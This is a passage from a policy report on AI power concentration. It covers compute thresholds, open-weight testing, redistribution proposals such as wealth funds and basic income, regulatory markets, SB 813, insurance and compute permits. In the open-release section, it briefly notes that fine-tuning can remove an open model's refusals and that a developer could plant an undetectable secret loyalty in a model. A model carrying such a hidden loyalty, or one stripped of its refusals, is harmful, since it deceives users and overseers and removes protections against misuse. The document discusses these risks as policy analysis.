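If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $12.5 million in six years, which supports Sacks's warning about fixed thresholds. The revenue test would still exempt the smallest companies from most duties. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year, but any changes it recommends would take effect only if the legislature acted on them.

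Most small AI companies adapt somebody else's model, often by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. Whether a rule covers them depends on how it counts that extra training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes a stricter limit of 15 percent. Under that limit, a company fine-tuning a model that cost $100 million to train would be covered only if it spent more than $15 million, which few small companies could afford.

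A broader definition of who must comply could cover many more small firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits for leading developers and includes companies that significantly extend a model's abilities, for example by giving it new tools. Such a rule would cover dangerous agents that a computing threshold misses. But a ten-person company can connect a model to a web browser and a bank account in an afternoon, so regulators would need to define what counts as a significant extension.

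Small companies may also lose customers, as small vendors did after the GDPR. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may buy from a well-known developer with a published audit, even if the law exempts smaller developers. A cheap certificate that any company could earn would probably help small companies more than an exemption.

### Whether testing would end open release

*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the technology adviser Eric Miller, argues that Amodei's testing proposal would push open-weight models off the market because only rich companies could afford independent tests. In Miller's view, small companies without billion-dollar training budgets would then lose the free models they build on and have to rent access from Anthropic or one of its competitors.

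The argument that compliance costs would shut out smaller firms is weak. The developer of an open model would pay for the test, not the thousands of companies that download the model. Amodei's proposal also exempts small laboratories, and a company large enough to be covered could afford to have its models tested.

Open developers have more reason to worry about what the test would measure. Suppose a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A company that sells access over the internet can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and users can remove the model's refusals with a little fine-tuning. If officials judge each model together with its safeguards, the closed version may pass while the open version fails, even though their abilities are identical. A testing law could therefore end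 the open release of frontier models without explicitly banning it.

Supporters of testing can reply that the law would only recognise a real difference in risk. Weaker open models would still pass, and developers may be able to make stronger ones safer before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from models' training data. The models then resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so the method would not satisfy every test.

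Even a justified ban would concentrate more power in closed developers. Open models limit what these developers can charge, because customers can switch if prices rise too far. If the law kept open models a year behind closed ones, closed developers could charge more for that year's advantage. Outside researchers would also lose access to the strongest models, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect that access.

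A rule can also remove competitors without making anyone pay for compliance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report on Chinese open-weight models that the Republican chairs of two House committees published in November 2026. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

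Suppose two American developers have 40 and 30 percent of a market and three Chinese developers have 10 percent each. The HHI is 2,800. If a rule removes the Chinese models and their customers divide between the American companies in proportion to market share, the HHI rises to about 5,100. These shares are invented, and new American open models would reduce the increase. The remaining companies would gain the same market power whether Congress acted on a real security risk or used it as an excuse.

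A developer might train a secret loyalty into a model before publishing it, and no existing test can reliably rule that out. This is a good reason to keep such models out of power stations, but a weaker one for keeping them out of a restaurant's booking system. The House proposal partly reflects that difference, since a company with no federal contracts or sensitive infrastructure could continue to use Chinese models. But a start-up that also wanted federal customers might have to build and maintain a second version of its product, adding another fixed cost.

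## Redistribution: whether sharing AI wealth also shares power

State regulation and agreements among companies both try to change how developers build AI. Redistribution mostly leaves that alone and changes who gets the money. People usually defend it as a way to prevent poverty, but its supporters also argue that without it a few people would gain far too much power, which would matter even if nobody went hungry.

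### What people lose if nobody needs their work

Workers have power because employers and governments need them. A software engineer can ask for a higher salary if a competitor would pay it, and a government that depends on taxes has a reason to build schools. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that these incentives largely explain why rich countries treat their people well, and that the incentives would disappear if AI did the work more cheaply. Parents would still want human teachers, but the state would no longer gain anything by paying for schools.

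The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty. A ruler who can sell oil does not need productive taxpayers. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

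Rulers with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, 109 infants per thousand still died in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think fear of revolt explains much of the difference, because rulers who faced a credible threat built welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people under advanced AI, since surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

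Researchers disagree about how far to trust the oil analogy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Victor Menaldo argues in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that weak institutions cause the damage and also push countries into relying on oil, and that oil itself tends to help countries develop. If Menaldo is right, a democracy with strong courts could rely on AI taxes without becoming an autocracy like Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine partly agree, citing research showing that countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil mostly escaped the harm. But oil still takes some workers to extract, and the prospect of running out gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. AI might eventually remove both limits.

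If work no longer gives people bargaining power, income or ownership would have to provide it. Income lets people turn down a bad employer, which is why Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination, has defended a basic income. Ownership gives people a legal claim on companies that no longer use their labor.

However, the same reasoning casts doubt on redistribution. A government with no reason to build schools also has no reason to keep paying a basic income. Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind states that did not. So in choosing among proposals, who could stop the payments matters more than how much they pay.

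### Who would control the money

The Windfall Clause, an early proposal published by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, asked AI developers to commit voluntarily to giving away much of any extraordinary profit, such as profit above 1 percent of world output. That threshold is about ten times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, so the promise would initially cost a company almost nothing. Whoever distributed the money would later have great power over the people who depended on it.

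OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares instead. Profits were still far below the cap, so nobody outside the company yet depended on the money above it.

OpenAI's more recent proposals give the state a larger role. In April 2026 it proposed a nationally managed wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies, along with taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Critics quoted by Goldman (2026) in Fortune called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". By July Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of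 their shares to an American fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), says that a commission would vote these shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. According to Newsday, the president would nominate the commission's seven members and the Senate would confirm them.

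A 5 percent stake and a 50 percent stake differ far more in power than in size. A holder of 5 percent of the votes can usually be outvoted. Suppose the commission had exactly half the votes, thousands of small shareholders had the rest, and a motion needed a majority. The commission could block any motion, and could pass one with the support of a single small shareholder. On the Banzhaf index, it would have almost all the voting power.

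The commission would also be the largest owner of every leading developer. It could make them all slow down without an agreement among them, which Sanders counts as an advantage. It could also stop them from competing on price, or order them all to drop their limits on government surveillance.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that the plan would give the public "a direct role" in determining AI's future. But seven commissioners would cast the votes, and other Americans could influence them only through elections. The president's supporters might fill the commission, and Trump has already dismissed FTC members whom the law was supposed to protect.

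The plan's aims of sharing income and control could also conflict. A $7 trillion fund would hold about $20,000 for each American. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill would pay dividends of $1,000, which would cost about $340 billion, or 5 percent of the fund, if everyone received one. If the companies reinvested their profits, the commission would have to sell shares to pay people, and would lose the votes attached to those shares.

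Government stakes have support well beyond Sanders. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump has said "the public will become very rich" if AI companies give something back. His administration had already agreed to take up to 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlook their benefits for civic life.

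The critics fear different kinds of power. Sacks warned that state ownership would speed up the merging of government and corporate power and could lead to a social credit system, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would both control the companies and have a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies would welcome a government shareholder as insurance against regulation. Altman's 5 percent might give the companies much of this protection while giving the government very little control.

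### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* in June that ties its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment in the United States | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with AI changing many jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance for people who take worse-paid jobs, tax credits for employers who retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments for basic needs, rules that slow the loss of jobs |
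| Above any past peak | Possibly a basic income, a public wealth fund or shares for workers, with new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

The investment accounts come first because they take years to grow. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would eventually extend the accounts to all working-age adults and let them hold shares in AI companies as well as the index funds the law now requires.

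A basic income would come much later. The US government might not act until unemployment reached about 25 percent, its 1933 peak. By then many people would have lost the bargaining power to demand action. The unemployment rate also leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, which is why Anthropic wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income too. Congress could avoid some of the problem by passing a law now that would start payments automatically, as Anthropic proposes for unemployment benefits. But for the worst case Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

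Amodei suggests funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. The legislature would then control both the tax and the payment. Amodei's company has also committed $350 million of its own money to economic policy research and a fellowship programme, about what it spent on computing every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Whether AI profits could pay for a basic income

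Nayebi models how productive AI would have to become before the income from it could fund payments of $12,000 a year to every American adult, a total of about 11 percent of national output. In the model, machines and software do a fixed 42 percent of tasks, and AI makes them better at those tasks without creating new jobs.

Let $R$ be the share of national output that goes to the owners of this automated capital. Running costs take a share $c$ of that income, and the government captures a share $\Theta$ of the rest through taxes or ownership. The government's revenue, as a share of output, is then

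$$\Theta(1-c)R.$$

Nayebi assumes that costs take 60 percent of each dollar and the government captures 14.5 percent of the rest, roughly the effective American corporate tax rate. The government therefore gets 5.8 cents of each dollar ($0.145 \times 0.4 = 0.058$).

Putting the paper's other figures into the model gives a starting value for $R$ of about 0.14. If AI makes automated tasks $\gamma$ times as productive, $R$ becomes $0.14\,\gamma^{1/0.66}$, where 0.66 measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Setting revenue equal to 0.11 and solving for $\gamma$ gives

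$$\gamma = \left(\frac{0.11}{0.058 \times 0.14}\right)^{0.66} \approx 5.6.$$

Automated tasks would have to become 5.6 times as productive. If the government captured a third of the income, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Capturing all of it would lower the threshold only to about 1.6, so Nayebi concludes that most of the benefit comes from moderate capture rather than nationalisation.

The figure of 5.6 cannot be right, though. A government that gets 5.8 cents of each dollar could not raise 11 percent of national output even if AI earned every dollar in the economy. The formula reaches 11 percent only if AI earns 190 percent of output. With costs at 60 percent, the government would have to capture at least 27.5 percent of the remaining income for any improvement in AI to be enough, unless a lot of the money came from abroad. If it captured a third, AI would still have to earn 83 percent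 of all output. This correction strengthens the paper's main argument, because waiting for better AI would never make up for weak taxation. At today's rate, a payment of 5 percent of output, or about $5,500 per adult, would be possible only if AI earned 86 percent of output.

In the model, a more concentrated market also makes the payment easier to fund. When only a few companies compete, they can keep prices high and make extra profits that the government can tax, instead of undercutting one another and passing the savings to customers. At today's capture rate, Nayebi's formula gives a threshold of about 5.4 with ten equal firms, 4.5 with two and 3.4 with one. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because these numbers have the same flaw as the original estimate and the formula makes a single firm's extra profit as large as the whole economy.

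Nayebi does not recommend monopoly, because its extra profits come from charging customers higher prices. A household that received a $1,000 dividend but paid $1,500 more for AI services would be worse off. Redistribution could also become politically dependent on the concentration it was meant to offset. Once the government relied on AI profits to pay millions of people, it would lose revenue whenever a new competitor cut prices or a safety regulator delayed a model. Recipients might oppose both to protect their payments.

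A wealth fund could reduce this danger by owning companies in every industry. If competition made AI cheaper, the fund would lose on its shares in AI developers but gain on its shares in the businesses that buy from them. Sanders's fund would start with shares only in AI companies, so it would have the strongest reason to protect their profits.

Taxes and funds like these would mainly help countries that have AI companies. A country that only buys AI services might collect little, and Nayebi warns that treating the profits as belonging to the companies' home countries could deepen inequality between states. If the American government shared its revenue abroad, it would gain power over other countries as well as over its own citizens.

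### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska and Norway both turned oil income into public wealth. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature cannot spend. Since 1982 the fund's earnings have funded an equal yearly dividend for nearly every resident.

Alaska law set out how to calculate the dividend. But oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money to reduce a budget deficit, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A sitting state senator and two former ones sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend was like any other spending, so the legislature had to approve it every year and the governor could veto it.

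Alaskan voters objected to the smaller dividend, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay it in full. The legislature usually approved less, and in 2025 people received $1,000. The fund's earnings had also become a main source of money for the state government, so a bigger dividend left less for schools and police. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. Alaskans still have free elections and can move elsewhere for work. People who depended on an AI dividend for most of their income would have less power than Alaskans to resist a cut.

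Norway's government spends some of its sovereign wealth fund's money through the ordinary budget and does not pay citizens a dividend. A guideline limits this spending over time to the fund's expected return, currently 3 percent a year. Drago and Laine put the fund's value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has much less power over companies than its size suggests. It invests only abroad, so politicians cannot use it to control Norwegian businesses. It cannot hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company, and it typically holds between 1 and 2 percent. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with more than three-quarters of the votes cast.

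Several bodies also check the fund's manager, which is part of the central bank. The finance ministry sets its mandate, parliament debates major changes, and the manager publishes its holdings and votes. A separate ethics council can recommend selling a company's shares. But even a well-run fund can come to depend on the largest technology companies. In November 2025 parliament suspended ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly because the government feared the fund would have to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

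Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, as Drago and Laine stress, so its success may be hard to copy. An American AI fund that followed Norway's rules would share income without giving the president control of AI developers. It would also give the public almost no say over how those companies developed AI.

### Land reform with and without titles

Land reform lets us compare owning something with having permission to use it. After the Second World War, governments in Taiwan and South Korea limited most landowners to about three hectares and sold the excess land on easy terms to the tenants who farmed it. The share of South Korean farming families who owned no land fell from about half in 1945 to less than a tenth by the 1960s. Most farmers became owners, and landlords lost their power over villages.

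The state still had power over these farmers after they owned their land. Taiwan's government had a monopoly on fertiliser, and until the early 1970s it made farmers pay for it in rice at a poor rate. Both countries remained dictatorships until the late 1980s. The reforms broke the power of landlords but did not weaken the government, and may have strengthened it by removing a group that could have opposed it.

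Mexico redistributed about half its territory between 1917 and 1992. Most of it went to communities called ejidos, whose members could farm a plot but could not legally sell it or use it to secure a loan. Many depended on a state bank for credit, which the ruling party, the PRI, could use to reward or punish them. In *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (2016), Michael Albertus and colleagues argue that the PRI withheld full property rights to keep farmers dependent. They found that the government distributed more land in election years and where unrest was more likely. The PRI's support also lasted longer in states with more land reform.

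A later policy change in Mexico allowed a more direct test. From 1993 a national programme gave ejido members certificates to their plots, reaching different communities in different years. Alain de Janvry, Marco Gonzalez-Navarro and Elisabeth Sadoulet (2014) compared election results before and after the certificates arrived. The PRI, which had started the programme, did not gain votes, while the main conservative opposition party's vote share rose by about 7 percent of its average. This shows that the PRI could not rely on the farmers' gratitude once they had something it could not easily take back. It does not prove that they had earlier voted for the PRI out of fear, since they may have voted for the conservatives because market-friendly policies benefit owners.

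### Water tanks and votes in Brazil

An experiment in Brazil gives stronger evidence that secure possessions can make people less dependent on politicians. In the dry northeast, poor families often ask local politicians for water, medicine or other help, and may offer their votes in return. Before the 2012 local elections, Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler, Marco Gonzalez-Navarro and Simeon Nichter randomly chose which of 1,308 households would get a cistern, a large tank that collects rainwater from the roof (*Vulnerability and Clientelism*, 2022).

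Families with cisterns asked politicians for fewer private favours. The drop was largest among people who had regularly talked to a politician before the campaign. Sitting mayors, who usually have the most favours to give, also received fewer votes where more people had cisterns. The researchers assigned the cisterns at random, so differences between the families are unlikely to explain the result.

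Heavier rainfall also reduced requests for favours, which suggests that security mattered more than ownership itself. A reliable basic income might have a similar effect. But politicians can cut a payment, as Alaska's legislature did, more easily than they can take back a cistern, and they have no control over rainfall.

### What each form of sharing does to power

When the government pays people, it still decides how much they will get next year. Property is harder to take away, because the state would have to change the law or ignore it, and the owner could go to court. This protection depends on how well the courts work, and shares can still lose value or stop paying dividends.

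| Form of sharing | Who gains power, and of what kind | Compared with doing nothing | Who can check it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall promise | The company and its chosen distributors decide who gets money | Small until profits are huge | Courts, if the promise is a contract | Easily, before the profits arrive |
| Basic income or dividend | Legislators control people's income; recipients can refuse bad jobs | Large if few people have other income | Voters | Easily, by cutting the payment |
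| Public fund with small stakes | Managers choose investments | Small | Parliament and the public, if the fund publishes its votes | Gradually, by selling shares |
| Public fund with half the votes | Commissioners control companies, and the president nominates them | Very large | The Senate and courts | By selling shares, but the buyers may gain control |
| Individual accounts | Holders gain property; fund managers may gain votes | Small for many years | Holders, if they can vote or move their money | Hard, without taking people's property |

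Individual accounts look best on the last question, but they may do little to share control. When an account holds an index fund, the fund's manager usually votes the shares. Millions of small owners could therefore strengthen a few asset managers, much as investment funds gained control of many companies after Czech voucher privatisation. Some Americans already have a similarly indirect stake in the AI industry through public pension plans, which Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expects to profit long before any national AI fund exists.

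Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful than rely on payments, and they want technology that lets ordinary people compete with large companies. A capable AI model that people can run on their own computers may be the closest thing to a resource they control themselves. Its developer could not raise the price or cut off access, though the model would gradually fall behind newer ones and people would still need chips to run it. But nobody could recall it if it turned out to be dangerous.

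## Markets designed to reward safety

Unlike sharing out AI profits, a market could give developers a new reason to make their models safer, if safer models sold better or cost less to insure. Supporters also expect a market to spread power more widely than an agency would, because many buyers and sellers would make the decisions.

### The case for using a market

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can run an economy well, because the necessary information is scattered among millions of people. In one of his examples, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less. They don't need to know what happened to the supply, and no official has to work out which of them can most easily switch to another metal.

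Knowledge about AI safety is scattered. A hospital learns where a model misreads scans, and a bank learns how fraudsters trick a model. No agency could collect all this and turn it into rules before the next model came out. Amodei calls this weakness of regulators "the Hayekian point".

Markets also make it harder to control an industry through its regulator. If ten competing bodies checked AI models, someone seeking that control would have to win over most of them instead of a single agency.

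But a price reflects only the costs that the buyer or seller has to pay. If a model helps a terrorist start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought anything from its developer, so the danger won't affect what the model costs. Hayek himself accepted, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that prices could not deal with the smoke and noise of factories. A market for AI safety therefore needs someone to make developers pay for the harm they might do to other people, and whoever does that largely decides how much safety the market produces.

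### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments decide what regulation should achieve and let private regulators compete to achieve it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark's company, Anthropic, would have to buy the service. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
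2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator, which can set rules, inspect the developer's systems and collect fines. A dissatisfied developer can switch to another regulator.
4. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

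The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to hold safety constant. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better methods, including AI that monitors other AI, which they doubt governments would develop themselves.

Their example is biological weapons. To get a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its tests give "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to help make certain toxins. A government panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and therefore how safe the models had to be, while the private regulators would decide how to test them.

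The scheme might also make international rules easier. One private regulator could hold licences in several countries, and a developer that hired it could sell in all of them. The United States and China could each decide what outcomes to require without first agreeing on technical standards.

Hadfield and Clark admit that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI. This is a serious problem at the frontier, where a handful of developers would be the only customers. Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but that advantage disappears when there are about as many regulators as developers. The scheme seems better suited to software that screens job applicants or drives cars, which many companies make.

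### California's SB 813 and the bills that followed

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are a milder version of the same idea, because they assess AI systems but don't govern the companies that make them. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have rewarded developers for using IVOs, and its history shows how much the reward matters.

The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have had the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models. Nobody could have sued over an injury caused by a certified model unless the harm was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither that company nor the software's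 developer. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of bodies qualified to do the certifying.

Legislators then weakened the reward to a rebuttable presumption. Under a 2025 amendment, a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but victims could have produced evidence that it had not.

A later version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objecting that this would "concentrate significant authority" in seven people who could not possibly know enough about every industry. The Chamber was making Hayek's argument against a bill whose supporters described it as market-based.

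The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 did not include the presumption or the commission. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs by January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

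A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate set of rules for California.

Other legislatures have tried different ways to create demand for verification. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July requiring major frontier developers to have an annual independent audit. A draft federal bill released in June would have required an audit every six months by a federally licensed IVO. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to the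 Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Ohio's House Bill 628, which had committee hearings in March 2026, would revive the presumption that California dropped. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, verification would be voluntary, and the attorney general would license the IVOs and could revoke their licences. Such a presumption moves some power from juries to private verifiers, because a verifier's approval makes it harder for a victim to win. California's final law leaves that power with the courts but gives developers much less reason to seek verification.

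### Insurance and other pressure from customers

Some market pressure on developers needs no new regulator. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four mechanisms. Insurance spreads risk and puts a price on it. Auditing lets outsiders learn how a company's systems work. Procurement standards let customers refuse products that don't meet their requirements, and due diligence lets investors check for dangers before they invest.

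The paper uses a standard formula to explain why a company might pay for safety. If an AI system has an expected return of $E$, the return varies by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the buyer's dislike of risk is $\lambda$, then the system is worth

$$E - \lambda\sigma$$

to that buyer. Suppose a hospital expects an AI system to save $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $6 million, and its $\lambda$ is 1.5. The system is worth $10 - 9 = 1$ million dollars a year to the hospital. If an audited system had the same expected saving but a standard deviation of only $2 million, it would be worth $7 million. The hospital would pay up to $6 million a year more for it.

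This calculation covers only the hospital's own gains and losses. It leaves out patients the system harms, unless they can sue, and all strangers. Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

A liability law could make an AI developer account for the harm its model does to other people. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage, and its developer must pay for all of it. The developer's expected loss is $20 million a year. A safety measure that costs $5 million and halves the risk would cut that loss by $10 million, so it is worth buying.

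A start-up with $300 million in assets would not take the same measure, because it can't lose more than it has. Its expected loss is only $6 million, so the measure would save it $3 million and cost $5 million. Compulsory insurance removes this problem. If the start-up had to buy $1 billion of cover, its insurer would bear the whole loss and could charge about $10 million a year less for the safer model.

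Insurers have changed behaviour like this before. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who replaced their roofs after their premiums rose. But insurers know much less about how often AI will cause a disaster than they do about storms and roofs. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. The paper suggests that insurers could pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years but lose their value after a disaster. No insurer or investor could pay for the largest catastrophes, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

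The state would still make the main decisions, because legislators would choose how much insurance to require and who was liable for what. Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability rules, which only governments can make. That concession carries some weight because Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which has promoted private verification in several states. Insurers would also gain power, since a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate.

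### Permits for computing power

A government that wanted to slow AI development could limit the total computing power that developers use for training. It would issue permits, each allowing a certain number of operations, and let developers buy and sell them. A developer that used more than its permits allowed would pay a fine.

Suppose developers A and B must together cut their planned training by 10 units. Each unit costs A $10 in lost profit and costs B $30, perhaps because A has less valuable projects that it can postpone. If the government orders each to cut 5 units, the cost is

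$$5 \times \$10 + 5 \times \$30 = \$200.$$

Now suppose the government gives each developer enough permits for all but 5 units of its planned training, and lets them trade. A sells 5 permits to B for $20 each and cuts 10 units, while B cuts none. The same total cut now costs $10 \times \$10 = \$100$, half as much as before. Both developers gain, because A receives $100 for extra cuts that cost it $50, and B pays $100 to avoid cuts that would have cost it $150.

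The government didn't need to know which developer could cut more cheaply, because the trade revealed it. This is where Hayek's argument is strongest. But the trade didn't determine that the total cut should be 10 units rather than 2 or 50. Whoever sets that total has the decisive power, and can speed up or slow down the whole industry by changing one number.

How the government hands out permits matters too. If it gave them to existing developers in proportion to past use, a newcomer would have to buy from its competitors, who could refuse to sell. Large developers might also buy permits to keep them from rivals. If OpenAI bought all of Anthropic's permits, the HHI for the compute used by the five frontier developers would rise from about 2,220 to about 3,280. Auctioning permits and capping how many one company could hold would reduce these dangers.

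Computing power also differs from most things that governments ration, because a thousand small training runs are probably less dangerous than one run that uses the same total. Trade could therefore concentrate computing power in the developer with the most ambitious model, raising the risk even if the total stayed within the limit.

### What happened with sulphur dioxide

The best-known success of tradable permits is the American programme to reduce sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain and lung disease. Congress created the programme in 1990. It began in 1995 with the 110 dirtiest plants and expanded in 2000 to nearly all large plants that burned fossil fuels. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one ton of the gas.

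Sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013), report estimates that the programme cost 15 to 90 percent less than telling each plant what to do would have. The range is wide because researchers compared the programme with different rules. Some of the saving came from railroad deregulation rather than the permits, because low-sulphur coal from Wyoming had become cheaper to transport and many plants could cut emissions just by changing fuel.

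The market depended heavily on the state. Congress set the cap and gave nearly all the permits to existing plants for free. Every plant had to measure its emissions continuously and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Almost every plant stayed within its permits, and any that didn't had to pay $2,000 for each extra ton, roughly ten times the usual price of a permit in the 1990s, and make up the excess the following year.

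Sulphur dioxide does more harm where more people breathe it, so it mattered where permit trading moved emissions. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018), by Ron Chan and colleagues, compared actual emissions in 2002 with what would have happened if each plant had kept to its own permits. Trading had moved emissions toward the crowded eastern states, causing more than $2 billion of extra damage to health. The paper estimates that the programme saved only about $200 million a year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates. The programme as a whole still did far more good than harm, because the cap had reduced emissions so much. The extra damage occurred because the trading rules treated every ton as equal, and a compute market that treated every operation as equal could have the same problem.

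The programme also shows that a government can undo a market like this. Under the 1990 law, a permit was not a property right. After 2005 the EPA issued stricter rules, courts rejected some of them, and later versions limited trade between states. The price of a permit fell from more than $1,000 to less than $1 by 2012, so the permits that plants had saved lost nearly all their value. The government's power to change the rules protects the public if the original cap turns out to be too loose, but it also makes everyone in the market dependent on the decisions of officials and judges.

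### Bargaining over data

AI developers depend on text, images and other data that millions of people produce, but hardly any of those people can bargain over it. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million a year without the work of 10,000 medical writers, but almost nothing if just one of them withheld their work. A writer who negotiates alone can charge almost nothing, but if all 10,000 refuse together to supply their work, they can ask for up to $5,000 a year each.

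*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers and other groups bargain with AI developers through trusted organisations called data intermediaries. Members would stop developers from collecting their work without permission and let the intermediary negotiate for them. It could ask for payment, reports on how developers used the data, or limits on that use. A group of biologists, for example, might license its data only to developers that tested whether their models could help someone make weapons.

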